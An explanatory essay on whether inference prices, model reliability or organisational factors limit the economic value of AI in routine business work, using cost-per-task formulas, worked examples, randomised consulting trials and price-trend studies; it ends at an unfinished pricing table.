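# Cost or capability: what limits the economic value of AI in conventional industries

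## What it means for cost, capability or organisation to be the limit

AI adds economic value to an industry when firms use it and their work then costs less, takes less time or comes out better. Current language models can read a contract, answer a customer's letter or fill in a customs form. Economists and business writers disagree about why firms outside the technology sector do not give these models more of their work. Some think the limit is cost, because the models are good enough for a great deal of office routine but too expensive to run on all of it. Others think it is capability, by which they mostly mean reliability, since a model that handles nine letters in ten correctly leaves somebody to find the tenth. Still others think the models are already cheap enough and good enough, and that the limit is organisation, meaning the firm's data, its habits and the rules it works under.

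Conventional industries are those outside technology, such as manufacturing, trade, insurance, health care, construction and public administration. Routine business work means tasks that recur in large numbers, follow rules a new employee can learn in a few weeks, and produce a result a colleague can judge quickly. For example, a wholesaler matches suppliers' invoices to its orders, an insurer sorts incoming claims, a hospital's billing office assigns codes to treatments, and a building contractor assembles the papers for a permit. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the product page for the company's cheapest model, lists similar tasks among its suggested uses, including form filling, data entry and moving information between applications. Software development is not included in this definition, though much of the measurement discussed below comes from that field.

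### Tokens, inference and agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. Inference is running a trained model on a task. A firm that wants a model inside its own software calls it through an API (application programming interface) and usually pays by the token, at a higher rate for the text it receives than for the text it sends. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI bills as output even though the customer never sees most of it.

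For prompts of ordinary length, Anthropic charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Haiku 5.5. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page for its most capable generally available model, lists $8 and $40, which is 80 times as much. Excluding hidden reasoning, processing a 600-word letter and writing a 150-word reply would cost about a fiftieth of a cent with Haiku and about a cent and a half with Fable.

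AI agents can be expensive to run because they use many tokens. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a search function or a browser. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models from 2025 on 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code. Most of the extra tokens were input, because the software sends the model the whole record of earlier steps at every step. If an agent adds 1,000 tokens per step, its record is only 50,000 tokens long after fifty steps, but the software has sent about 1.3 million tokens in total. Vendors discount repeated input steeply, yet input still made up most of the bill. Customers also pay for failed runs, and the cost of a run is hard to predict. On the same problem, the most expensive run cost on average twice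 as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases used 30 times as many tokens.

### The firm's decision

A firm that acts on cost and benefit alone will adopt AI for a type of task when

(v − c) × N > F

Here v is the value of one acceptable result, c is the cost per completed task, and N is the number of tasks in the firm's planning period. F is the fixed cost of adoption, which covers integration, data, testing and training and doesn't depend on N. If staff already do the work, v is what the firm pays them for a result of the same standard; if nobody does it, v is what the result would bring in. If c exceeds v, the firm loses money on every task, so doing more tasks increases the loss.

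*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) builds the same comparison into a formal model of labour demand. A task takes a person one paid hour. The AI method takes some amount of computing, including retries, plus a fraction of an hour for review and correction. A producer gives the task to AI exactly when the AI method costs no more than the hour, and the savings must also cover any investment in integration. Halving the price of computing doubles the most computing a task can use and still be worth automating. That maximum falls in proportion to the time review takes, and when checking the work takes as long as doing it, even free computing would save nothing.

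The cost per completed task has several parts:

c = (a + k) / r + e

The price of the model affects a, the inference cost of one attempt, and its reliability determines r, the share of attempts that succeed. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides a by r to get the expected cost of one correct answer. If an attempt costs ten cents and 80 percent of attempts succeed, a correct answer costs 12.5 cents on average. When a model cannot do the task at all, r is zero and the cost is infinite. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which can understate the cost. In the software experiment, all eight models failed the same 100 problems out of 500, and retrying problems like these mostly adds cost.

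Firms don't have the answer key that comes with a benchmark, so they have to pay someone to find out which results are right, and k stands for that check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats verification as a separate constraint. Abundant computing drives down the cost of producing an output, while the scarce time of experienced people limits how cheaply anyone can verify it. If experts' wages rise faster than their checking speeds up, verification becomes more expensive even as it gets quicker. Verification is hardest where the outcome takes years to show, as in venture capital. Most routine business work is easier to verify because it can be checked on the spot, as when a clerk compares an invoice with an order.

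Some errors get past the check, and e is their expected cost per result. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) includes financial liability, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation in e, and assumes that e is higher for riskier cases and does not fall as the system becomes less reliable. For example, a misfiled newsletter complaint costs almost nothing, whereas a wrongly refused insurance claim can end in court.

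Organisation can affect F, N and v. It raises F because a firm usually has to make complementary investments (clean data, new skills, redesigned processes) before a model is useful. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), the fixed cost is mainly the engineering team that develops, trains and maintains the system. Organisation lowers N when departments guard their data or when a rule reserves certain cases for staff. It can also lower v, since five minutes saved on a letter are worth nothing to the firm until somebody uses them for something else. Regulation raises k if it requires a person to sign every decision, and sets N to zero if it prohibits the use outright.

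None of this appears in studies of exposure, which measure which tasks AI could technically perform, whether or not using it would be profitable.

### Why price and performance are hard to separate

Whether AI is getting cheaper for a firm depends on whether its task needs a level of performance that older models already reached or the best available. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined price records from April 2024 to November 2025 with benchmark results. They found that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model available at the time rose by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the best models grew larger and reasoned at greater length.

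The listed price per token also does not determine what a task costs. Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks model prices, reproduces figures from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis for several small models. Haiku 5.5 scored about 19 on the firm's index at its lowest effort setting, for roughly four cents a task, and about 34 at a high setting, for 25 cents, although the price per token was the same. Muse Ember, a small model from Meta with the same token prices for shorter prompts, roughly matched Haiku's higher score for 12 cents a task.

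Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* argues that because performance improves predictably with data and computing, virtually any level of it could in principle be had at some price, and a system that does not exist is one that would cost too much to build. On this view, a limit on capability is also a limit on cost. That is sound over the long run, but it does not help a firm that needs a task done this year. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy on a given problem peaked at intermediate spending and then levelled off, and that the expensive runs were full of repeated viewing and editing of the same files. A buyer often cannot raise accuracy from 80 to 95 percent by paying for more tokens, and has to wait for a different model.

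A less reliable model also costs more to use, because it needs more retries, checking and repair. A firm may therefore truthfully report that AI is too expensive when the expense is the time a clerk spends on the model's mistakes.

### A test for the binding constraint

Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2008) argued in *Growth Diagnostics* that the binding constraints on an economy differ from setting to setting, and that reformers with limited political capital should identify them before choosing a policy. The same idea applies to a firm. The binding constraint on AI is the one that would raise AI's value the most if it were eased and everything else stayed the same. To find it, one compares the gains from halving the price, raising reliability, or removing an internal obstacle.

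Two invented cases show how the limit can differ between firms. Each firm has 25,000 cases a year, but a company rule bars the model from handling 5,000 of them. Each has fixed costs of $20,000 a year and pays $1 to check each attempt. The check catches every error, 80 percent of attempts succeed, and failed attempts are repeated until they succeed. One firm uses a model to sort letters at five cents an attempt, and each sorted letter is worth $2.50. The other uses an agent to prepare case files at $4 an attempt, and each finished file is worth $10. Before fixed costs, a completed letter costs $1.31 and a completed file $6.25. After fixed costs, the first firm gains $3,750 a year and the second $55,000.

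| Change, everything else unchanged | Added yearly gain, letters | Added yearly gain, case files |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the price of inference | $600 | $50,000 |
| Raise the success rate from 80 to 95 percent | $4,100 | $19,700 |
| Drop the house rule | $5,900 | $18,800 |
| Halve the fixed cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Inference is 80 percent of the cost of a result for the case files but under five percent for the letters, so cheaper tokens hardly matter for the letters.

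Some of these changes are harder to bring about than others. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured, the price of a given performance halves in about four or five months without any action by the firm, while raising reliability by 15 points or changing a house rule may take far longer. Adoption also depends on thresholds. If the letter-sorting firm faced fixed costs of $30,000, it would not adopt at all. Halving token prices, improving the success rate or ending the house rule would not be enough on its own to change that, but the cut in fixed costs would. A constraint that has little effect at one firm can prevent adoption at another, and once a firm has eased one constraint, a different one binds.

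### Price elasticity and latent demand

The table holds the number of tasks fixed when the price falls. In practice, a lower price also brings in latent demand, which is work that firms do not find worth giving to AI at the current price but would at a lower one. Price elasticity measures the size of this response as the percentage change in use that goes with a one percent change in price.

Suppose an insurer could use a model to summarise any of its 100,000 claim files a year. At $1.00 a summary, it orders 20,000, for the most complicated files. At $0.90, it orders 23,000. The 10 percent price cut has raised use by 15 percent, an elasticity of −1.5, and the extra 3,000 summaries were latent demand at the old price. Spending rises from $20,000 to $20,700 because use grew proportionally more than the price fell. Had the insurer ordered only 21,000, the elasticity would have been −0.5 and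 spending would have fallen to $18,900. Some of the other files might not be worth summarising at any price.

Bloomberg's *AI Is Hitting the Sweet Part of the S-Curve* (2026) cites OpenAI as evidence that demand for AI is elastic. The company's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while the price of a given level of performance fell steeply. The column likens this to the growth of British coal consumption after steam engines became more efficient, known as the Jevons paradox. The comparison is suggestive, but the models also got much better in those two years, so the revenue figures can't separate the effect of lower prices from that of better quality.

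### A narrow claim and a broad one

People who say cost is the limit may mean either of two things, and much of the disagreement comes from their not saying which.

The narrow claim is that inference prices are the limit, so firms would do much more with the models they have if tokens were cheaper and nothing else changed. Gautam Mukunda argues in a Bloomberg column, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished, that the opportunity lies in "not better AI, but cheaper AI". Gundlach and colleagues assert in passing, without testing it, that inference costs "impose binding constraints on usage and diffusion" in many practical settings, including agents.

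The broad claim concerns the total cost of adoption, including integration, checking and fixed costs. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* gives the example of a bank that must adapt a model to its private data before a chatbot can serve anyone. If few customers use the chatbot, the bank may not recover that cost, even if the AI handles each enquiry more efficiently than a person. In the letter-sorting case, the broad claim is true and the narrow one is false. The two claims call for different remedies, since a price war among model vendors would not help the bank.

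Cost can be defined so broadly that it includes organisational limits. Harvard Business School's *Why Your AI Strategy May Be Failing* describes an initiative with Microsoft that brought together leaders from a dozen global organisations and traced stalled AI projects to structural frictions within firms. (Microsoft sells AI to such firms, so it has reason to prefer an explanation that does not fault the product.) If every such friction is given a price and counted as a cost, no evidence could count against the conclusion that cost is the limit. A workable definition of cost covers only what a firm can buy, such as engineers, clean data and training courses. A department head's consent then belongs under organisation, and a regulator's permission to let a model decide a claim belongs under regulation.

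## The argument that cheaper AI would release more value than better AI

People who hold the narrow claim, that inference prices are the limit, rely on four premises:

1. There is a great deal of routine or low-value work that AI could take on, including work that nobody does today.
2. Current models can do this work acceptably.
3. AI costs more than the work is worth.
4. Demand would rise strongly if the price fell.

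If all four premises are true, cheaper AI would release a lot of value. They don't show that it would release more than better AI, because a more reliable model would also make AI usable for new work, and the premises don't compare the two gains. Premises 2 and 3 also have to hold for the same model. The narrow claim is true only if some model does the work well enough but costs too much, so a cheap model that makes too many mistakes is no evidence for it.

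### Missing markets

In the March 2026 column in Advisor Perspectives, Mukunda starts from what economists call missing markets, transactions that ought to happen but don't because no one can profitably supply the service at a price buyers will pay. Nearly 50 million Americans go to court each year without a lawyer. Millions of small business owners and freelancers make tax and financial decisions without professional help, since an accountant charges $150 to $400 an hour and the bill would use up whatever the accountant saved them. A client can find a lawyer for $2,000 an hour or for $100, but not for $10, so work worth less than the cheapest professional's fee goes undone.

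Mukunda then links price to required performance. Buyers expect a great deal of an expensive service and less of a cheap one, so if AI became cheap enough, the performance many users need would fall to roughly what models already deliver. Mukunda doesn't derive this link, but a short calculation shows when it holds. Suppose a correct answer is worth v to the buyer, a wrong answer does harm h, the price is p, and the buyer can't tell right answers from wrong ones. If a share r of answers is correct, buying pays when

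r > (p + h) / (v + h)

Suppose good tax advice is worth $300 to a shop owner and bad advice costs $100 in penalties. At a price of $200, the advice is worth buying only if it is right more than 75 percent of the time. At $20, that threshold falls to 30 percent, which is Mukunda's point. But if bad advice costs $900 in penalties, the threshold is 92 percent at $200, 77 percent at $20, and 75 percent if the advice is free. Once the price is low, the required accuracy depends mostly on the harm from errors, and further price cuts barely change it.

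To the objection that a chatbot is a poor substitute for a professional, Mukunda answers that most of these people have no professional, so they are choosing between AI and nothing. That is a good answer when mistakes do little harm, but nothing may be the better choice when they do serious harm. For example, an owner who claims a wrong deduction may owe a penalty, which is worse than overpaying a little by claiming none. Mukunda also quotes a survey as saying that people do not get "any or enough legal help", which includes people who got some.

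The column offers surprisingly little support for premise 3. Whenever a price blocks a transaction in the column, it is the price of human work. Mukunda reports that inference prices have been falling very fast, but doesn't say how much it would now cost to have a model prepare a tax return or a court filing, and so doesn't show that the cost is too high.

The usual evidence for premise 4 is historical. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the asset manager Apollo, wrote in May 2026 that Microsoft Excel made financial analysis and record-keeping affordable to many more businesses and did not reduce the need for accountants (Fortune, 2026). The precedent fits Mukunda's small firms well in one respect, since many of them keep their own books in a spreadsheet. It fits less well in another, because a spreadsheet adds a column correctly every time, so cheaper spreadsheets brought no extra checking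 of the arithmetic.

### The two consulting trials

Mukunda's evidence that a market appears when advice becomes affordable comes from two randomised trials. Both tested human consultants, and both began in 2008.

In the Mexican trial, 432 firms in the state of Puebla, with about 14 employees on average, applied for subsidised consulting. In *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises*, Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar (2018) describe offering places to 150 of these firms, chosen by lot, and keeping the other 282 as a control group. (Mukunda writes that all 432 got access.) A local consultant spent four hours a week with each participating firm for a year. The market price averaged about $11,900, of which the firm paid between 10 and 30 percent, depending on its size. Only 80 of the 150 firms took up the offer.

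After a year, productivity in the firms that received an offer had risen by about a fifth of a standard deviation relative to the control group, while the effect on profits depended on the statistical method. Later social security records, for 2010 to 2014, implied a gain of 5.7 employees per firm, or 57 percent. This estimate is uncertain because the records covered only 253 of the firms, and the researchers received yearly averages for each group instead of data on individual firms, so the regression has only 14 data points. The difference in employment was not statistically significant in any single year.

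The trial's figures on who bought consulting are more useful for the question of price. About 10 percent of the control firms used management consultants, against 53 percent of the firms with the discount. When Bruhn and colleagues asked 108 control firms why they had never hired a consultant, 46 percent said it would be a good investment but they lacked the money. Another 22 percent didn't know what the benefits would be, 19 percent hadn't considered it, and only 6 percent thought it wasn't worth the cost.

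So a high price keeps willing buyers out, as Mukunda argues. But these firms differ from the ones in premise 3. They thought the service was worth its price but could not raise the cash, and Bruhn and colleagues judge that the returns may well have justified the full fee. A firm without the cash for an $11,900 consultant may still be able to afford a chatbot subscription. The firms had also all applied to the programme, which makes them keener than most, and the researchers did not vary the discount at random. J-PAL's *Boosting Firms' Productivity in Mexico with Consulting Services*, a summary by the research network that specialises in such trials, lists the effect of pricing on access as a question that still needs research.

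The firms in the Indian trial were much larger, with about 270 employees each, which put them in the top one percent of the country's manufacturers. For *Does Management Matter?* (2011), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues hired an international consultancy to work in 14 treatment plants and six control plants at textile firms near Mumbai. Every plant received a month of diagnosis. The treatment plants then received four months of help introducing 38 standard practices, such as recording quality defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn. Their use of these practices rose from 26 to 63 percent. The estimated productivity gain was 11 percent in the 2011 working paper and 17 percent, the figure Mukunda uses, in the 2013 published version. The published version also reported that the treated firms opened more plants within three years. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan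 and colleagues, 2020) found that after nine years the treatment plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still well ahead of the control plants.

Mukunda concludes from the two trials that the main barrier was access to expert advice, not businesses' rejection of it. The Indian evidence points the other way. Bloom and colleagues offered free consulting to 66 firms, but only 17, about a quarter, committed to it. Those that refused mostly said that they needed no help with management or that their senior managers couldn't spare a day a week. Owners of the participating firms had never heard of about 15 percent of the practices, and they believed, mistakenly in the researchers' view, that a much larger share would be unprofitable. A shortage of capital did not directly stop them from adopting the practices, although the consultancy's normal fee of at least $250,000 might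 have been hard to finance.

The trials show that good advice can be worth far more to a firm than it costs, and that firms often go without it, but they are weak evidence for preferring cheap advice to good advice. Bloom and colleagues considered using cheaper local consultants in several hundred plants, but decided that only an extended engagement with high-quality consultants would have a measurable effect. The control plants received the diagnosis and a detailed written analysis without the months of help, and their use of the practices rose by 12 percentage points, compared with 38 in the treatment plants. A chatbot's advice is closer to the written analysis. An agent that could set up the stock records itself would be closer to the full treatment, but it would also use far more tokens and need more supervision.

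Cheaper forms of human advice also have a poor record. Bruhn and colleagues review studies of classroom training for very small businesses, which improved bookkeeping but had little or no effect on results. In Ghana, individual consulting reduced tailors' profits until they dropped the advice and went back to their old methods. The alternative for those tailors was no advice at all, which would have left them better off.

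### What Thompson and Saccocio mean by cost

In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, a 2026 article for Fortune, Neil Thompson and Damian Saccocio seem at first to agree with Mukunda. They write that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, and that the question to ask about AI is what it costs. Someone who read only the headline could mistake this for the narrow claim.

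Their explanation shows that they mean something broader. They start from their group's research on computer vision, where the fixed cost of building a system made most tasks not worth automating. They say language models are much cheaper to start using, but that experienced workers found the best models' output usable without changes only about two-thirds of the time. A firm therefore has to work out where it can trust the model, and pay people to review its work or do the rest. In their view, getting from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive step. They advise managers to judge AI by "its full cost per task, including review and correction".

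This is the cost per completed task. In the letter-sorting example, a sorted letter would cost $1.58 if each attempt cost five cents, each check cost $1 and two-thirds of attempts succeeded. Halving the price of inference would save four cents, whereas raising the success rate to 95 percent would save 47 cents. A more reliable model is therefore cheaper by Thompson and Saccocio's definition, and for work like this, greater reliability may be the only cost reduction that matters. Their position is compatible with the view that AI needs to get better, and it does not support the claim that token prices are the obstacle.

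### Does AI cost more than the workers?

Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, made a blunter claim in August 2026. He told Business Insider that businesses won't replace everybody with AI because it would cost them more than their employees do, according to TechSpot's *Economist Steve Hanke says AI won't destroy most jobs* (2026). IT之家's *经济学家汉克：AI成本极高，难以大规模取代人力* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same interview, quotes him as saying only that this is true in many cases. Hanke attributes the cost to the huge amounts of water, power and physical capital that AI consumes. Unlike conventional software, which costs almost nothing to copy once written, a model uses computing power every time it serves a customer.

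Hanke is right that inference has a running cost, but a large total is a poor guide to the cost of one task. A power station costs billions, for example, but the electricity it produces costs cents per kilowatt-hour. Comparing AI with an employee requires knowing what each costs per finished letter or invoice, and Hanke doesn't give those figures.

The most quoted example in Hanke's favour comes from Bryan Catanzaro, vice president of applied deep learning at the chip company Nvidia. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports Catanzaro as saying that computing costs far more than the employees on the team. Rogelberg's headline, *'The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employee'* (2026), turned this into a general claim about AI and human workers. But deep-learning teams are among the heaviest users of computing. Landymore's other examples are also technical,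 including software engineers who run several agents at once and people with token bills above $150,000 a month. A clerk who has a model draft replies to customers uses a tiny fraction as much computing.

Peter Cappelli of the Wharton School, who studies individual workplaces before and after they adopt AI, makes a more careful case in Fortune (2026). He says that AI is expensive to introduce, that the really good tools cost a lot to use, and that nobody can be sure they will get cheaper. The first point concerns total cost and would hold even if tokens were free.

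If Hanke were right about routine office work, premise 3 would easily be true, but Mukunda's missing markets would be further from existing than Mukunda thinks. Most work that nobody does today isn't worth a person's wage, so a model that costs more than a person could not do it at a profit.

### If cheap models are already good enough

Dean Baker, another economist, thinks nearly the opposite of Hanke. In *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* (2026), he argues that AI is cheap and that almost no one has a use for the most advanced models. He says that Chinese companies' open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own machines, can do the vast majority of what people and companies might want from AI.

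Baker's argument is about the AI companies' revenue. A second article, *The AI Economics Don't Add Up* (2026), notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models at 50 cents per million output tokens. That is enough for about 75 twenty-page papers, so each paper costs two-thirds of a cent. To take in $1 trillion a year at that price, the companies would have to sell the equivalent of about 1.1 million papers to every American household.

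The same arithmetic is a problem for Mukunda's argument. Baker accepts a stronger form of premise 2 than Mukunda needs, but if the cheap models are good enough, premise 3 is false for most users. A shop owner who could get a twenty-page review of the accounts for less than a cent, and doesn't ask for one, is not held back by price. The owner may distrust the answer, not know what to ask, or have no time to read twenty pages.

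Baker asserts that cheap models can do most tasks but doesn't measure whether they can. The price of text is also only part of the price of a result, particularly for agents. Even if Baker is wrong and cheap models make too many mistakes for much business work, that alone doesn't support the narrow claim, because those businesses need a better model. Price is the obstacle only if a better model already exists, does the work well enough, and costs more than the work is worth. Short tasks rarely meet all three conditions, since even Fable 5.2 answers a letter for about a cent and a half. The narrow claim is most plausible for long agent runs, which can meet the conditions because they cost several dollars each, but these runs are very different from the simple, low-value tasks with which the argument began.

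### Why falling prices have not filled the gap

Another objection is that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold a year, so if price had been the barrier, some of the missing markets should have filled by now. Mukunda's own figures on unrepresented litigants have been about as bad for decades. Slok offered Excel as an encouraging precedent in May 2026, but in October he wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026).

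These figures may not include all the help people already get from AI. A litigant who prepares a case with a chatbot is still counted as having no lawyer, and an owner who asks a free chatbot about deductions adds nothing to a listed company's profits. But Mukunda expects companies to serve these markets profitably, and a large new business in cheap legal or tax help would be hard to overlook.

Licensing is one rival explanation. American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to give legal advice, so a company that sold it for $10 could be breaking the law however little its model cost to run. If these rules set the minimum price, that would explain why the cheapest lawyer costs $100 an hour, and cheaper tokens couldn't lower it. Licensing explains much less about small firms' taxes, because most states let people without a professional licence prepare returns for pay.

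Liability could deter companies from selling AI answers even where the law allows it. Suppose one answer in 200 leads to a $5,000 claim against the seller. The expected cost is $25 an answer, which rules out a price of $10. If the seller disclaims all responsibility, the customer bears the risk instead, which raises the harm h in the calculation above. The investor Mark Cuban, quoted in Fortune (2026), had a similar idea when he compared agents to interns who make mistakes and "don't take responsibility for them".

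Sellers also have to handle distribution, which means finding customers and persuading them. The Mexican consultants relied on word of mouth because they expected mass marketing to bring in clients who would not follow through. Bloom and colleagues note that Indian firms receive so many offers to save them money that they are unlikely to listen to one more. A seller of $10 advice has very little to spend on overcoming this reluctance. Some customers, like the mill owners who thought their quality was fine, also don't know they have a problem.

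The best reply for Mukunda is that the early price falls applied to models too weak for a tax return or a court filing, and making a useless answer cheaper creates no market. On this view, the relevant price fall began only when models became good enough for the work, and companies need time after that to build and sell a product. The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that capability was the limit until recently. It also implies that cheap services should now spread without a change in the rules, and should reach small firms' bookkeeping and taxes, where licensing is looser, before they reach the courts.

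Another reply is that only tokens have become cheap, while the finished service, which includes checking, insurance and marketing, has not. That may well be true, but anyone who makes this reply is now arguing that the cost of the whole service limits AI's value, rather than the price of the AI itself.

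## What one completed task costs

The price of the model can be anywhere from almost none to most of a service's cost, depending first on how many tokens a task uses. One attempt costs the input tokens times the input price, plus the output tokens times the output price, plus any charge for tools such as a paid database. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) works this out for an agent that resolves support tickets. Anthropic's mid-priced model, Claude Sonnet 5, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens in July 2026. At those prices, an attempt that uses 40,000 input and 8,000 output tokens costs 24 cents. If three attempts in four succeed, each resolved ticket costs 32 cents in tokens.

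### Cost-of-pass

Erol and colleagues use the term cost-of-pass for this figure, the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. To estimate it, they run a model repeatedly on the same problem with the same settings, count the successes and average the token cost. They then find the lowest cost-of-pass among the available models and a human expert, who they assume is nearly always right. Including the expert keeps the result finite even when every model fails, because the cost is then whatever the expert charges.

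The researchers tested ten models released in 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as a small Llama model from Meta. On problems from a hard American mathematics contest, the small model rarely succeeded, so a customer who could choose only between it and an expert would have paid an average of $15.33 a problem. With OpenAI's o3-mini in place of the small model, the average fell to $2.03. The researchers also tried to improve accuracy by running a model several times and taking the most common answer, or by having it revise its own work, but the improvement rarely justified the cost of the extra tokens.

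Costa, a consultant, compares three newer models on the support tickets. The prices are real, but the token counts and success rates are Costa's assumptions. The last column adds the cost of a person checking each attempt for one minute at $30 an hour.

| Model | Cost per attempt | Assumed success rate | Tokens per resolved ticket | Tokens and checking per resolved ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.24 | 75% | $0.32 | $0.99 |
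| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.13 | 45% | $0.29 | $1.40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.04 | 12% | $0.37 | $4.53 |

Flash-Lite costs by far the least per attempt but the most in tokens per resolved ticket. With checking included, its resolved tickets cost more than four times as much as Sonnet's, because the checker has to reject about seven failures for every success. Costa recommends trying Luna first and passing its failures to Sonnet, which comes to 31 cents per resolved ticket if the firm learns for free which of Luna's attempts failed. If a person has to check each attempt, the combination costs $1.20 and Sonnet alone is cheaper.

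### An invoice and an archive

Two invented examples show how much the price of inference can matter. In the first, a clerk who costs $30 an hour takes six minutes to process a supplier's invoice, so each invoice costs $3.00 by hand. With AI, the model's attempt costs 20 cents and a minute of the clerk's checking costs 50 cents. The clerk redoes the 10 percent of invoices that the model gets wrong, which adds an average of 30 cents and brings the total to $1.00 per invoice.

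The general formula is

c = a + k + (1 − r) × h + e

Here h is the cost of doing the task by hand. As before, a is the cost of the attempt, k is the cost of the check, r is the success rate and e is the cost of errors that get past the check. The earlier formula, (a + k) / r + e, applies when the firm repeats failed attempts until one succeeds. Repeating attempts would lower the cost of processing the invoice to 78 cents, but a model that misreads a smudged invoice once will probably misread it again, so it is safer to assume that a person takes over. The example also assumes that the clerk catches every mistake, so e is zero.

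If inference became free, the invoice would cost $0.80 to process. With inference still at $0.20, raising the success rate from 90 to 95 percent would reduce the cost to $0.85, and dropping the check would reduce it to $0.50. Dropping the check would be safe if failures were caught anyway, for instance because ordinary software flags every invoice that doesn't match its order. If wrong invoices went through unnoticed, the firm would spend only $0.20 on each invoice but take a loss on one in ten. That would save money compared with checking only if the average loss were below $8, and overpaying a single supplier could cost far more.

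A better model can therefore save money in two ways. It leaves fewer invoices to redo, and if it is reliable enough for the clerk to check only one invoice in ten, it saves another 45 cents. Cheaper inference can save at most the 20 cents the firm now spends on it. The price of inference would have to rise elevenfold, to $2.20 an attempt, before the clerk became the cheaper option. Leaving aside fixed costs, then, that price isn't what would keep this firm from using AI.

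In the second example, an insurer has a million old documents in its archive and would gain 5 cents from each one it could sort by subject. At 20 cents a document, the insurer would pay $200,000 for something worth $50,000. At 2 cents, it would pay $20,000 and gain $30,000 overall. Better accuracy wouldn't make the project worthwhile at 20 cents, because even a perfect label is worth only 5 cents. Having a person check every label would also cost too much, since a minute of checking costs 50 cents, ten times what the label is worth. The insurer could pay someone $500 to check a random thousand and estimate the error rate, but most of the errors would remain, so the project makes sense only if a misfiled document does little harm.

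Inference prices can rule out work when an attempt costs a lot relative to the value of the result. This applies to archives, old emails and recorded calls, which are numerous, individually worth little, and won't be checked one by one. It can also apply to long agent runs, as in the case files of the first section, where tokens made up most of the cost. Inference prices mostly don't rule out work that a person now does at an office wage and that someone will keep checking item by item.

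### How fast prices have fallen

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly, though estimates of the rate differ widely. Using three years of data on six benchmarks, the research institute Epoch AI tracked the price of matching scores that leading models had reached. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, when it appeared in March 2023. In December 2024 Microsoft's small model Phi 4 beat GPT-4's score on those questions for 12 cents per million tokens. The steepest falls came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI warned that they might not continue.

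Stanford University's AI Index 2025 has a similar figure for an older model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the price of GPT-3.5-level performance fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop. Both prices also appear in Epoch AI's data, so the Stanford figure adds little independent confirmation.

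The fall in price per token overstates how much cheaper a completed task became, because many newer models generate long reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) concedes that the institute's earlier analysis leaves this out and is probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for the longer reasoning by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it used to complete a whole benchmark, which is one reason they estimate that prices fell by a factor of only five to ten a year. That rate applies only to the models that offered the best value at the time, and prices across all models fell roughly half as fast.

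Costs also fell unevenly. On the PhD-level science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. A firm may therefore save less than the headline rates suggest if an old model could already do its task, though a science test is a rough guide to the price of office work.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the decline to better algorithms, which they estimate cut the cost by a factor of about three a year. Hardware contributed less. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. Competition explains some of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues saw one sudden price drop among closed models that open-weight models did not match, and they suspect that the vendors were cutting their margins.

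A firm that buys a new model every year sees prices fall more slowly. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-tier models every 1.55 years, or falls of 47 and 36 percent a year. These rates are lower than those of Gundlach and colleagues partly because models within a tier also improve, so the customer receives some of the progress as quality.

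### List prices in 2026

List prices for the best models have recently both risen and fallen. Costa notes that token prices levelled off in 2025 and have since risen for the most advanced models. In March 2026, Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) quoted May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, who predicted that model developers would raise prices when they went public "because they have to". Writer sells software that reduces its customers' token use, so it benefits when customers worry about token prices. A few months later, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had cut or frozen their prices within six weeks.

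Open-weight models don't have one list price, since any hosting company can offer them. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a forum post by the makers of a weekly price index, reports that these models cost 81 percent less than closed models on equivalent platforms. The table roughly estimates their price by taking 81 percent off Sonnet 5's. Its last two columns show the cost of reading a 2,000-word document to classify it, and of one attempt at Costa's support ticket. Both leave out discounts and any extra reasoning.

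| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Classify one document | Attempt one ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
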